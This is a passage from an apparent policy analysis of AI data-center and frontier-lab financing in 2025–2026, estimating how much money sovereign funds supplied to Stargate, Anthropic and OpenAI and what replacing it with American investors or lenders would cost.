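The cap is far below the $250 billion that Nvidia had been discussing (Fortune 2026), mostly because the deal covers only about half of the campus. If the $250 billion was for all 8 GW, the price fell from $31 billion per gigawatt to $25 billion in the final deal. Nvidia therefore became more cautious, but less so than one would think from the totals alone.

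Unlike a sovereign fund, a chipmaker can increase its own sales by making such a promise. Nvidia expects each generation of chips for the 4.25 GW to bring in $150–200 billion in revenue, and the site will use only its chips. Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, in which a supplier funds its own sales. It says OpenAI will pay the rent, and the denial holds as long as OpenAI can do so.

Nvidia also argues that it could find another tenant if OpenAI left. This is plausible if OpenAI fails because a rival takes its customers. It is much less plausible if demand for AI compute falls everywhere, which is the case lenders should worry about most. The backstop would be weakest then, because tenants would be scarce and Nvidia's own sales would be falling too.

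SB Energy also needs equity. OpenAI and SoftBank invested $1 billion in it earlier in the year, and Nvidia agreed to add $1.5 billion (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*). At Epoch's $14 billion per gigawatt, the buildings for 4.25 GW would cost about $60 billion. If lenders wanted owners to supply a third, as at Abilene, SB Energy would need about $20 billion of equity. Nvidia's backstop should reduce that amount, and SoftBank could invest more, but there is still a gap that a sovereign fund might offer to fill.

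SB Energy had hoped to raise some of the money through an IPO. International Business Times' *SoftBank's SB Energy Files for IPO* (2026) reports that the company's filing describes it as "substantially dependent" on OpenAI. By October, SB Energy was considering delaying the IPO until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

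The campus will also need a gas-fired power plant, which will cost $33 billion according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026). US officials say Japan is funding the plant under its 2025 trade deal, Axios reports in *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026).

### Paid, borrowed or only pledged

The amounts in this table overlap, so adding them would count some money twice. For example, SoftBank's money goes to OpenAI, which can use it to pay Oracle. The table leaves out the construction debt on Oracle's newer campuses in Texas and Wisconsin.

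| Source | Amount | Type | Status | Foreign sovereign capital? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crusoe and Blue Owl, for Abilene | About $5 billion | Equity | Paid | None known |
| JPMorgan, for Abilene | $9.6 billion | Debt | Borrowed | No |
| Oracle, for Abilene's chips | About $40 billion | Company spending | Planned in 2025; campus now nearly complete | No |
| Oracle's November share sale | $9.9 billion | Equity | Paid | Possibly some buyers |
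| Oracle's November notes | $10.0 billion | Debt | Borrowed | Possibly some buyers |
| Oracle's suppliers and customers | No amount given | Vendor financing, hardware, prepayments | In place, according to Oracle | Indirectly, through OpenAI's investors |
| SoftBank, in OpenAI | Close to $65 billion | Equity, with heavy borrowing behind it | Due by October 2026 | No |
| OpenAI and SoftBank, in SB Energy | $1 billion | Equity | Paid | Indirectly, through OpenAI's investors |
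| Nvidia, in SB Energy | $1.5 billion | Equity | Agreed in August 2026 | No |
| Nvidia, for Ohio | Up to $105 billion | Backstop | Promised; pays only after a default | No |
| Japan, for the Ohio power plant | $33 billion | State-directed capital | Pledged | Yes |
| OpenAI and SoftBank, in the joint venture | $19 billion each | Equity | Pledged in 2025; no payment known | No |
| MGX, in the joint venture | Probably about $3.5 billion, at most $7 billion | Equity | Pledged in 2025; no payment known | Mostly |

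None of the roughly $55 billion at Abilene is known to be sovereign money. MGX would have supplied about 8% of the founders' equity in the joint venture if it had paid half of the $7 billion. The largest sum of foreign state money connected with Stargate is Japan's $33 billion for the power plant, and Japan is an ally that most proposals for a joint project would include.

These figures understate the sovereign share because OpenAI pays for compute partly with its investors' money. A sovereign fund that buys OpenAI shares therefore helps pay for Stargate even if it never invests in a data center.

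## How much of the leading AI companies' equity comes from sovereign funds?

Stargate's landlords can borrow against buildings and long leases, but the AI companies have raised much of their money by selling shares. If foreign sovereign capital has been necessary anywhere, it is probably in those share sales.

### Amodei's memo

The strongest insider argument that foreign sovereign capital is needed comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In July 2025 he wrote to staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar because staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf money. WIRED obtained the message and published parts of it.

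Amodei disliked the decision. He conceded in the memo that the money would "enrich dictators", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*, but he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a hard principle to run a business on. Amodei had previously argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI arrives, and The American Bazaar notes that Anthropic had refused Saudi money.

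Amodei's memo should be taken seriously as evidence of what Anthropic's leadership believed at the time. He was defending an unpopular decision, which gave him a reason to exaggerate how necessary it was, but he was writing privately to employees who might well have preferred a refusal, and he admitted the main objection to the plan. He wrote "much harder", not "impossible", so under the test of need his claim is about delay and extra cost.

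The extra cost could have been large in July 2025. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, according to Fortune (2026). That round raised $3.5 billion (Institutional Investor), enough to buy less than a tenth of a gigawatt of data center. Selling $10 billion of new shares at the March price would have meant giving up about 14% of the company. By May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion, an increase Amodei could not have counted on, and raising the same $10 billion would have taken only about 1%.

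The memo's argument may also apply better to a single company than to a whole industry. If OpenAI and xAI take Gulf money and Anthropic refuses it, Anthropic may fall behind even if all three could have managed without the money. A joint project that included all three would have no American rival to fall behind. It would still have Chinese rivals, but they raise far less from the same investors.

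What happened next can't settle whether Amodei was right, because Anthropic did take Gulf money. It does show who else was willing to invest.

Anthropic closed its next round less than two months after the memo leaked, raising $13 billion at a valuation of $183 billion, three times the March figure (Anthropic, 2025). ICONIQ led the round with Fidelity and Lightspeed, all private American firms, and Singapore's GIC was one of many significant investors. So private investors were willing to lead a large round even in 2025. They may have been more willing because they expected the Gulf funds to invest too, since a company with more possible backers is less likely to run out of cash.

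### The 2026 rounds

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together raised $237 billion in four private rounds in the first half of 2026. Sovereign funds took part in all four rounds.

| Round | Total | Sovereign funds known to have taken part |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | $30 billion | GIC (led with Coatue), MGX (co-led) |
| Anthropic, May | $65 billion | GIC (co-led), MGX, Temasek, QIA |
| OpenAI, March | $122 billion | MGX (co-led) |
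| xAI, early 2026 | $20 billion | MGX |

Anthropic's February round is the best evidence that sovereign funds mattered. GIC led it with Coatue, an American investment firm (GIC, 2026). A lead investor usually negotiates the price and commits a large sum before other investors decide whether to join. MGX was one of five co-leads, along with D.E. Shaw, Dragoneer, Founders Fund and ICONIQ, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026).

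Three months later, Anthropic raised $65 billion, more than twice as much, with no sovereign fund in the lead. The four lead investors were Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia, all American private firms, according to Anthropic (2026). GIC was one of six co-leads, a rank below them, while MGX and Temasek appeared in a longer list of significant investors. Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* reports that QIA also invested again. Large cloud companies had already promised $15 billion of the total, so $50 billion was new money.

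Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which is recent sales projected over a full year, rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May. Growth like that would attract almost any investor, so the May funding round probably reflects Anthropic's sales more than the amount of private money available for AI in general.

OpenAI's round was the largest of the four, and the least is known about the sovereign money in it. MGX co-led the round, its fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Varghese, but the amount MGX invested isn't public. Even a very large investment of $10 billion would have covered only 8% of the round.

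The amount MGX invested in xAI's $20 billion round isn't public either. Elon Musk merged xAI into SpaceX in February 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and MGX now counts SpaceX among its investments. A joint project formed by merger would inherit its companies' sovereign investors in the same way. SpaceX went public in June and raised $75 billion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, nearly four times what xAI had raised in its last private round.

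### What the funds paid for their Anthropic shares

GIC is the only one of these funds whose spending on Anthropic is public. It invested more than $4.5 billion over three rounds and owned about 1% of the company after the November listing, according to Le Fil IA's *Comment Notable Capital, GIC et Baillie Gifford ont massivement misé sur Anthropic* (2026), an automated French summary of a TechCrunch report. The two figures are consistent. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, a 1% stake is worth $15 billion, a little over three times what GIC paid, which is plausible for a fund that bought at valuations of $183 billion, $380 billion and $965 billion.

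The three rounds raised $108 billion in total, so GIC supplied about 4% of the money. CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) ranks GIC among the company's biggest backers, but it is far behind Amazon and Google. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts Amazon's stake after the listing at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%. Before the listing, Amazon had invested about $18 billion and Google about $23 billion, together roughly nine times as much as GIC. Two venture capital firms, Menlo and Lightspeed, also had larger stakes than GIC; *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) reports that each was worth $25 billion.

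MGX hasn't published its total investment in Anthropic, but we can estimate it roughly from its profit. An MGX spokesperson told Bloomberg that the firm had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic at the end of the first day of trading. GIC's shares were then worth about $17.5 billion, a gain of $2.90 for every dollar invested. If MGX had paid the same average price as GIC, it would have invested about $7 billion and owned about 1.5% of Anthropic.

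That estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. MGX already held shares before February 2026, some of which it may have bought cheaply, and it bought more in the listing, when shares were expensive. It invested about $3 billion if it paid half as much per share as GIC on average, or about $12.5 billion if it paid 50% more than GIC.

The amounts Temasek and QIA invested are not known. If each paid as much as GIC, which is probably an overestimate because neither led a round, the four funds would have supplied about $20 billion in total. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed for its listing, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). So sovereign funds might have supplied about 15% of the cash in exchange for 4–5% of the company.

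Sovereign funds have provided a much larger share of the cash invested in the leading AI companies than they hold of the equity, because they mostly bought late, at high prices. This is fairly good news for an allied project, since a company that is already worth a lot can take a large amount of sovereign money without giving up much ownership, whereas a new project with no track record could not.

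The same filing shows that Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, because its customers had covered most of its costs. If it had not received the $20 billion of sovereign money and nobody had replaced it, the company would still have had about $110 billion, well above the $70.7 billion of commitments that fall due in the year after September 2026.

So it is hard to name a data center that Anthropic would have had to give up. Unspent cash is useful too, and Anthropic's bank balance presumably reassured Google, Amazon and others when they signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars with such a young company. But $110 billion would have been nearly as reassuring as $131 billion. A more serious problem is that Anthropic raised $95 billion of the total in February and May 2026, so the cash it had in October is weak evidence of how scarce money was when Amodei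 wrote the memo.

### MGX's $49 billion fund

MGX may have more money to invest in AI than any other sovereign investor here. Its fund closed in June 2026 at $49 billion, $4 billion above its target, and it had already invested in 14 companies. MGX aims to have more than $100 billion in assets, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi’s MGX scoops up $49bln via AI-focused fund*.

*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the fund's outside money came from sovereign funds in the region, pension funds around the world and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale. The split between Abu Dhabi's own money and outside investors' money isn't public.

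This affects the test of need, because some of the money invested through MGX would still reach AI companies if MGX disappeared. A pension fund in Canada or the Netherlands that invests through MGX could presumably also buy AI shares directly or through an American manager. Some of the money would not get in, because the outside investors include other Gulf states and because MGX can join funding rounds that a pension fund might never hear about.

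Abu Dhabi still decides how MGX invests. The firm's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

MGX's $49 billion puts a rough limit on how much of the industry's funding it could have supplied. If MGX had spent all of it on the four private rounds in 2026, it would have covered 21% of them. AI companies of all kinds reportedly raised $416.6 billion in 2026 by July, though that total is hard to trace to its source. MGX's $49 billion would be about 12% of it.

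The true share must be much lower, because the fund had not spent all its money by then and MGX also invests in chips, data centers and drug discovery. But MGX can invest alongside its Abu Dhabi backers as well as through the fund, so $49 billion is not a strict upper limit.

The fund would pay for about 1.1 GW at Epoch's price, or for the first 13 months of a 5 GW allied project. A 20 GW project would use it up in a little over three months. Abu Dhabi could cover a shortfall in one year's budget, but it could not fund a project of that size by itself.

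### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It priced them at $83 each, above its initial range of $70–78, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). The public offering and a concurrent private sale to companies together raised $107.3 billion, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

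The banks that ran the sale also had an option to buy extra shares, which brought the total to nearly $120 billion. About $2 billion of this went to selling shareholders, and some went to fees. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion. That is almost six times the rough estimate of what the four sovereign funds had invested over several years.

Some of the money Anthropic raised had already been promised. Google bought $10 billion of shares, which reduced the financing it had agreed to provide by the same amount, and AMD's $2.5 billion also counted against an earlier promise. Excluding these two purchases, Anthropic raised about $104.5 billion in new money.

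Anthropic's $26 billion private sale had seven buyers: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and TSMC. None is a sovereign fund, and their new shares carry no vote on general matters. Five of the seven already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, so they can expect to get some of their money back as sales. This makes them more willing to invest, but it also makes their purchases weaker evidence of what an ordinary investor would pay.

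The public sale is better evidence. Investors ordered close to seven times the shares on offer, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Gulf News. MGX, a sovereign fund, bought shares in the sale. But the sale would have fallen short without sovereign funds only if they had placed about 85% or more of the orders.

Order books exaggerate demand because investors ask for more than they want when they expect to receive only a fraction of their order. But even if real demand was half of what the orders suggested, it would still have been three and a half times what the sale needed. For the sale to have fallen short without sovereign funds, they would have had to account for more than 70% of that demand, which is hard to believe for a sale this large.

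### Could other investors have taken their place?

In 2026, Anthropic, at least, could almost certainly have raised enough money without sovereign funds. Private American firms led its $65 billion round, investors wanted far more shares than its listing offered, and it had spent very little of its cash.

Replacing the sovereign funds would probably also have been cheap. If Anthropic had needed to cut its share price by 10% in May to raise the same $65 billion without them, it would have sold about 7.4% of the company instead of 6.7%. Existing shareholders would have been slightly worse off, but the company would have had the same money for compute.

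The market as a whole also turned out to be deep. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $182 billion in less than six months from their listings and the accompanying private sale. A 20 GW project would need $176 billion a year for five years. But a company can go public only once, and some of the investors who bought Anthropic shares in November had presumably been setting money aside for months.

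The evidence from 2024 and 2025 is much weaker. Anthropic refused Saudi money and still reached the frontier, but it had backing from Amazon and Google. Amazon alone initially invested about $8 billion, starting in 2023. A developer without a backer like that might have needed a sovereign fund in those years, and Amodei evidently thought even Anthropic was close to needing one.

Excess demand in a boom is also weak evidence of how much investors would buy in a falling market. Dina quotes a strategist who described the listing as "late in the A.I. cycle". Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on their first day and $88.91 on their second, a fall of 8.5%. They were still above the offer price, but the fall cut MGX's paper gain by more than $2 billion if the estimate of its stake is about right.

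If AI shares fell by half, many of the private investors that led the 2026 rounds would have less to invest and would probably want to spend it on the companies they already own. Coatue, D1 and D.E. Shaw have backed both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one bad year could hurt several of the investors that might replace a sovereign fund. A project that started building in a boom and needed more money in a slump might therefore need a sovereign fund after all, and the fund would have to be still willing to buy.

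The main limit of the 2026 evidence is that investors were buying shares in very successful businesses. Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Investors paid $83 a share because they expected profits, and a project that did only training and research would earn none.

Such a project might not attract seven buyers for every share, and sovereign funds might not buy either, because they also want profits. MGX's spokesperson told Bloomberg that buying over several rounds had kept its average entry valuation attractive, which is what any private investor would say. A sovereign fund might accept a lower return if its government got chips or access to models in exchange, but then the member governments might find it cheaper to fund the project themselves.

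## Could American companies and lenders replace the sovereign money?

Anthropic's listing showed that private investors would pay heavily for one very successful company, but replacing sovereign funds across a whole project is a bigger job. If sovereign funds supplied 10% of a $500 billion build (about 11 GW at Epoch's price) and the project spent evenly over five years, other investors or lenders would have to provide $10 billion a year to replace them. The 10% assumption lies between MGX's likely share of the founders' equity in Stargate (8%) and the rough estimate of the sovereign share of Anthropic's cash (15%).

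American savers have far more than the missing $10 billion. US retirement plans and accounts hold over $40 trillion, US mutual funds about $30 trillion, and US insurers about $9 trillion. These 2025 figures are rounded and overlap, because many retirement accounts hold mutual funds. That shortfall is 0.025% of the retirement savings alone. But savers have already invested nearly all of this money elsewhere, so the project would have to offer enough to make them switch.

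### The cloud companies' own cash

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the four largest cloud spenders, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, had $62 billion of free cash flow in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures imply that the four spent about $640 billion on capital projects in those twelve months, so their operations brought in up to $700 billion of cash, and probably somewhat less, because Fitzgerald counts some leased equipment as capital spending.

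Very little of the $62 billion is dependable. In the third quarter, Amazon's free cash flow was about –$33.5 billion, Alphabet's –$9.1 billion and Meta's –$2.1 billion, according to *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Microsoft's was positive, at $18.6 billion, partly because outside suppliers delivered some of its computing capacity late. S&P Global expects these four companies, Oracle and SpaceX to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029.

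The cloud companies therefore have little spare cash, but they still choose what to spend $700 billion on. The $500 billion project would take $100 billion a year, or about a seventh of that. A project that rented from these companies, or included them as members, could use data centers they were going to build anyway. But the companies would have to turn away other customers to free up the capacity, and they would want to be paid for that.

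### Bonds and new shares

The five largest cloud companies, including Oracle, had taken on $121 billion of new debt in 2025 by late November, compared with an average of $28 billion a year over the previous five years (Edwards, *OpenAI’s partners are carrying $96 billion in debt*, 2025). The Bank of England expects cloud companies' bond sales to exceed $305 billion in 2026, or around 8% of all bonds sold by companies with investment-grade ratings (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). That implies total investment-grade sales of about $3.8 trillion a year, which another $10 billion would increase by less than 0.3%.

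Sovereign funds mostly buy equity. Bonds can fund equity too if a large company borrows on its own credit and uses the money to buy shares in the project, as SoftBank has done with OpenAI. If Alphabet did this, bondholders would be relying on its advertising and cloud income rather than on the project, so they would charge much less interest than they would charge the project itself.

Alphabet has also sold new shares. In June 2026 it announced a plan to raise $80 billion, according to the Reuters story *AI company Anthropic files to list shares, heating up race with OpenAI* in the Miami Herald. Berkshire Hathaway, the American conglomerate, would buy $10 billion of shares privately. Banks would sell another $30 billion to the public, half of it in securities tied to preferred stock that later converts into ordinary shares. Alphabet would sell the remaining $40 billion gradually at market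 prices.

Two days later Alphabet increased the total to $84.75 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). Dina (2026), in *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure*, calls it the largest stock offering ever. Despite that headline, Alphabet had yet to raise nearly half of the money, because it had not started the gradual sales. Even so, one American investor put in as much in a single purchase as sovereign funds would supply to the example project in a year. The speed also matters, because speed is one of the main arguments for sovereign money.

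### Private credit

Private credit means loans from asset managers and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond market. The largest example so far in AI is a $35 billion deal in June 2026, in which Apollo and Blackstone financed more than 1 GW of computing hardware for Anthropic (Apollo, 2026).

Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, the financing before the filing* describes a deal in which a company set up for that deal alone borrows money, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom, which helps design the chips, has to cover up to $29 billion. Broadcom could reduce its loss by taking over the lease or selling the equipment, though nobody knows what five-year-old AI chips will sell for.

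In the chip deal, the owners reportedly put in only about $800 million of equity, a little over 2% of the cost, compared with about a third at Abilene. They needed so little because Broadcom took on most of the risk that equity investors would normally bear. The amount of equity a project needs therefore isn't fixed, and a strong American guarantor can replace a sovereign shareholder without putting up much cash at the start. In *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, Campbell and Pau call this risky for Broadcom, and it would presumably be riskier each time the company repeated it.

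The three companies plan to repeat the deal and want to finance more than 20 GW by the end of 2028. At $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 GW would cost $700 billion, about 30% of all the money that Apollo and Blackstone manage. The two firms could not put that much of their clients' money into chips for a few AI companies, so they would have to bring in many other lenders. By August, Broadcom was already looking for up to $100 billion of debt, including $60–70 billion of senior notes, which borrowers repay before other debts in a bankruptcy (SiliconANGLE's *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (2026)).

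### Broadcom's notes

Under a separate contract, Broadcom has also agreed to lend to Anthropic directly by accepting up to $42 billion of notes (IOUs) in place of rent for chips. That is about a third of a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic expected to issue none of the notes before its listing.

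The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found both rates in the filed contract. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt every quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so a $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. The holder may be able to convert the debt into Anthropic shares.

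This financing is expensive, and in one sense it isn't new money. Anthropic postpones part of a bill rather than receiving $42 billion that it could spend on buildings or salaries, and Broadcom still has to pay to have the chips made. If Broadcom borrows for that, much of the money comes from the same bond buyers and private lenders that everyone else is approaching.

Vendor financing also tends to become unavailable when the customer needs it most. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that some defaults could make a large part of the lease due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay. It also warned of conflicts of interest, since Broadcom is both supplier and lender. Other American backers also attach conditions. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. A project that turned down sovereign money to avoid outside influence would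 have to examine these terms just as carefully.

The table compares each source with the $40 trillion in US retirement savings and with the $10 billion a year that the example project needs to replace.

| Source | Amount | Share of $40 trillion | Multiple of $10 billion | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow of four cloud companies | Up to $700 billion a year | 1.8% | 70 | They already spend nearly all of it |
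| Cloud companies' bonds | Over $305 billion in 2026 | 0.8% | 30 | Adds to heavy debts |
| Alphabet's share sale | $84.75 billion planned | 0.2% | 8 | Raises less per share if the price falls |
| Apollo and Blackstone's chip deal | $35 billion | 0.09% | 3.5 | Relies on Broadcom's guarantee |
| Broadcom's notes | Up to $42 billion | 0.1% | 4 | Costs 9% and only postpones rent |

The cash flow comes from customers rather than savers, so its percentage only indicates its size. The rows also overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total.

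### What holds American investors back

Rules limit how much any one fund can put into a single project. A US mutual fund can call itself diversified only if, across three quarters of its portfolio, no issuer makes up more than 5% of its assets. Mutual funds can also hold no more than 15% of their assets in investments that are hard to sell, such as shares in an unlisted company. State laws set similar limits for insurers, and trustees of private pension plans have a legal duty to diversify.

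Under these limits, ten mutual funds with $100 billion each could supply the full $50 billion by putting 5% of their assets into the project. But most managers would stay well below the cap for an unlisted project with no profits.

The rules may also miss the concentration that matters most. A fund could own bonds from Oracle, SB Energy and the owners of Abilene, but all three issuers depend on OpenAI paying its bills. Some data center bonds are even more concentrated, backed by a single borrower or a single building. IEEE Techblog's *Can the debt fueling the new wave of AI infrastructure buildouts* reproduces a 2025 New York Times report in which the hedge fund manager Dan McNamara warns of large losses on such bonds if today's chips are obsolete in five years.

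Lenders have begun to act on doubts like these. Bonds from AI infrastructure companies fell for several weeks in the fall of 2026, according to 财联社's *标普：科技巨头，还有大量未披露AI负债* (2026). In July S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to BBB–, the lowest investment-grade rating, because of its high AI spending and uncertain path to profit. Another cut would put Oracle's bonds off limits to many funds and insurers. That helps explain why Oracle paid up to 8.65% interest on the notes it sold in November.

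S&P also thinks the biggest technology companies have more AI debt than investors know about (Jones 2026, *Top hyperscalers likely to have more AI-linked debt than now known*). Much of this hidden debt would be guarantees for data center builders and smaller AI firms. Guarantees made the Apollo deal possible, so lenders who start to distrust them would again want owners to put in more equity. S&P's Mark Habib saw no need to change any ratings yet, but suggested this could change if it became clear that spending was unsustainable.

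A falling share price has a more direct effect. On October 29 Alphabet's shares fell 12.64% to $283.82, after a quarter in which it spent more on equipment than its operations earned (EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026)). Berkshire had paid $351.81 for the same class of shares. The new price is 19% lower, so Alphabet would have to issue 24% more shares to raise $10 billion than it would at Berkshire's price. Press estimates of its lost market value during the day ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, about as much as the example project would cost.

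Competition for capital will probably increase. S&P expects AI infrastructure investment to exceed $1.3 trillion by 2027 (Gibson 2026, *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*). An extra $10 billion would add little to that total, but the project would be competing for it with companies that have customers and profits.

### The Bank of England's warning

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank is concerned that stress in one part of the financial system is now more likely to spread to others. It had seen only limited spillovers by then, even though Nasdaq companies had just lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week and then partly recovered.

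The Bank of England estimates that the large cloud companies have slightly more than $4 trillion in debts and other commitments. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), that total includes leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup credit as well as ordinary debt. It is therefore much larger than what the companies have borrowed, and it isn't a forecast of losses, but much of it would be hard to cancel if AI revenue disappointed.

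An allied project that relied on five American sources of money would risk losing them all at once, because they may all depend on the belief that AI will be profitable. If investors came to expect less revenue from AI, share prices would fall, and companies would raise less from each new share. Lenders would ask for more equity just as equity became harder to sell. The chipmakers' guarantees would be at their weakest, and cloud companies with negative free cash flow would probably be the first to cut their building plans.

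A downturn would also make compute cheaper, because some data centers would lose their tenants and chipmakers would have to compete on price. A project with cash could buy half-finished sites for less than they cost to build. It would therefore benefit from raising money before it needs it, as Anthropic did in 2026.

### What it would cost to replace the sovereign money

The yearly cost of replacing sovereign money is the size of the build, times the share that sovereign funds would have supplied, times the extra return that the new investors demand. For a $500 billion build, a 10% share and three extra percentage points, it is:

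$500 billion × 0.10 × 0.03 = $1.5 billion a year

That is 0.3% of the construction cost. A fairer comparison is with the annual cost of owning the data centers, which is about $97 billion for 11.4 GW at Epoch's $8.5 billion per gigawatt. The penalty adds roughly 1.5% to that. It would also build up slowly, starting at about $0.3 billion in the first year, when the project would have raised only a fifth of the money.

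The three points are an assumption, and a fairly high one. Broadcom's contract adds only four points for notes that Anthropic issues during a breach, when the lender has good reason to worry. The next table varies both numbers.

| Sovereign share replaced | 1 point more | 3 points more | 5 points more | 10 points more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% ($25 billion) | $0.25 billion | $0.75 billion | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
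| 10% ($50 billion) | $0.5 billion | **$1.5 billion** | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 20% ($100 billion) | $1 billion | $3 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |
| 30% ($150 billion) | $1.5 billion | $4.5 billion | $7.5 billion | $15 billion |

Only the bottom right corner of the table looks like a real obstacle. There, an extra $15 billion a year would raise the yearly cost of the data centers by about 15%, enough for governments to notice. In most of the table, the extra cost of doing without sovereign funds is smaller than the uncertainty about what a gigawatt costs.

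The formula leaves out two things that could matter more than the rate. First, a large new demand for capital can raise the price of all of it. If replacing the sovereign 10% made every other investor ask for half a percentage point more, the project would pay another $2.5 billion a year on the full $500 billion, bringing the total to about $4 billion, which is still affordable.

Investors may also be unwilling to provide the missing equity at any price. If lenders require equity to cover a third of the cost, as at Abilene, losing $50 billion of equity also means losing $100 billion of loans. The project would shrink by $150 billion, or about 3.4 GW. Such a shortfall is unlikely in the markets of 2026 for a project with paying customers or a strong guarantor, but much more likely in a slump or for a project that sells nothing.

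### Sovereign money inside American funds

Replacing a sovereign fund with an American investment firm doesn't always remove the sovereign money. Pension plans, insurers and foreign states invest through firms such as BlackRock, Apollo and Blackstone, which seldom publish how much comes from each client.

The purchase of Aligned Data Centers, a US operator, is the clearest case of foreign states investing alongside American companies. BlackRock, its infrastructure business, Microsoft and MGX set up a joint investment partnership in 2024, and the Kuwait Investment Authority and Singapore's Temasek later joined as investors. In October 2025 the partnership, MGX and BlackRock's infrastructure business agreed to buy Aligned at a value of about $40 billion. At least three foreign states had money in what news reports could fairly call a BlackRock deal, and one of them, through MGX, was itself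 a buyer.

The 10% in the calculation looks too low, because American funds also raise money from foreign states. Suppose these funds supply another 30% of the build and get a fifth of their money from foreign states. The sovereign share would then be 16%, and replacing all of it at three extra percentage points would cost $2.4 billion a year. If every sovereign investor pulled out at once, some of the American funds expected to fill the gap would also shrink.

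Whether a project should mind sovereign money that comes through a fund depends on what it wants to avoid. A state that invests in a BlackRock fund is usually a limited partner, which supplies money and shares the profit while the manager picks the investments and votes the shares. The state might learn something from the manager's reports, and the manager might want to keep an important client happy, but the state has no direct say in the company's decisions. MGX's position at Aligned is different because it also bought in directly. A project worried about control could accept the limited partners and ask only about direct owners. If it objected to enriching a particular government, it would have to ask every fund for a list of clients.

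### Foreign savings and foreign owners

The American economy as a whole does need foreign capital. Americans buy more from abroad than they sell, and the resulting deficit, including investment income, has recently been around $1 trillion a year. Foreigners use the extra dollars to buy American assets, including government bonds, company bonds, shares and buildings. This means the country invests more than it saves, and foreign savings cover the difference. A trillion-dollar AI boom increases the need for those savings, and the Bank of England thinks AI investment may already be pushing up interest rates around the world.

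The United States can draw on foreign saving without Abu Dhabi owning part of an AI company. If MGX sold $10 billion of AI shares and bought US Treasury bonds instead, the sellers of those bonds would have $10 billion to invest. An American pension fund among them could buy the AI shares. The United States would still draw on as much foreign saving as before, but the pension fund would own the shares.

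The pension fund would want a higher return for swapping a safe bond for a risky share, and the three extra points in the calculation cover that. The cost would be larger if the Gulf states took their money out of dollar assets altogether, because borrowing costs would then rise slightly for everyone in the United States. But Japanese and European investors hold far more American assets than the Gulf does, and most have never asked for a seat on an AI company's board.

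## Could the US government pay for the project itself?

Unlike private investors, the federal government doesn't need a profit and can borrow in bad years, so it is the natural backer for a project that does only training and research. It could afford even the 20 GW project, but Congress might well refuse to fund it.

### The bill as a share of the budget

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) prepares budget forecasts for Congress. For fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, its report *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) forecasts federal spending of $7.77 trillion, including $901 billion for defense. The report's figures imply a GDP of about $33.3 trillion.

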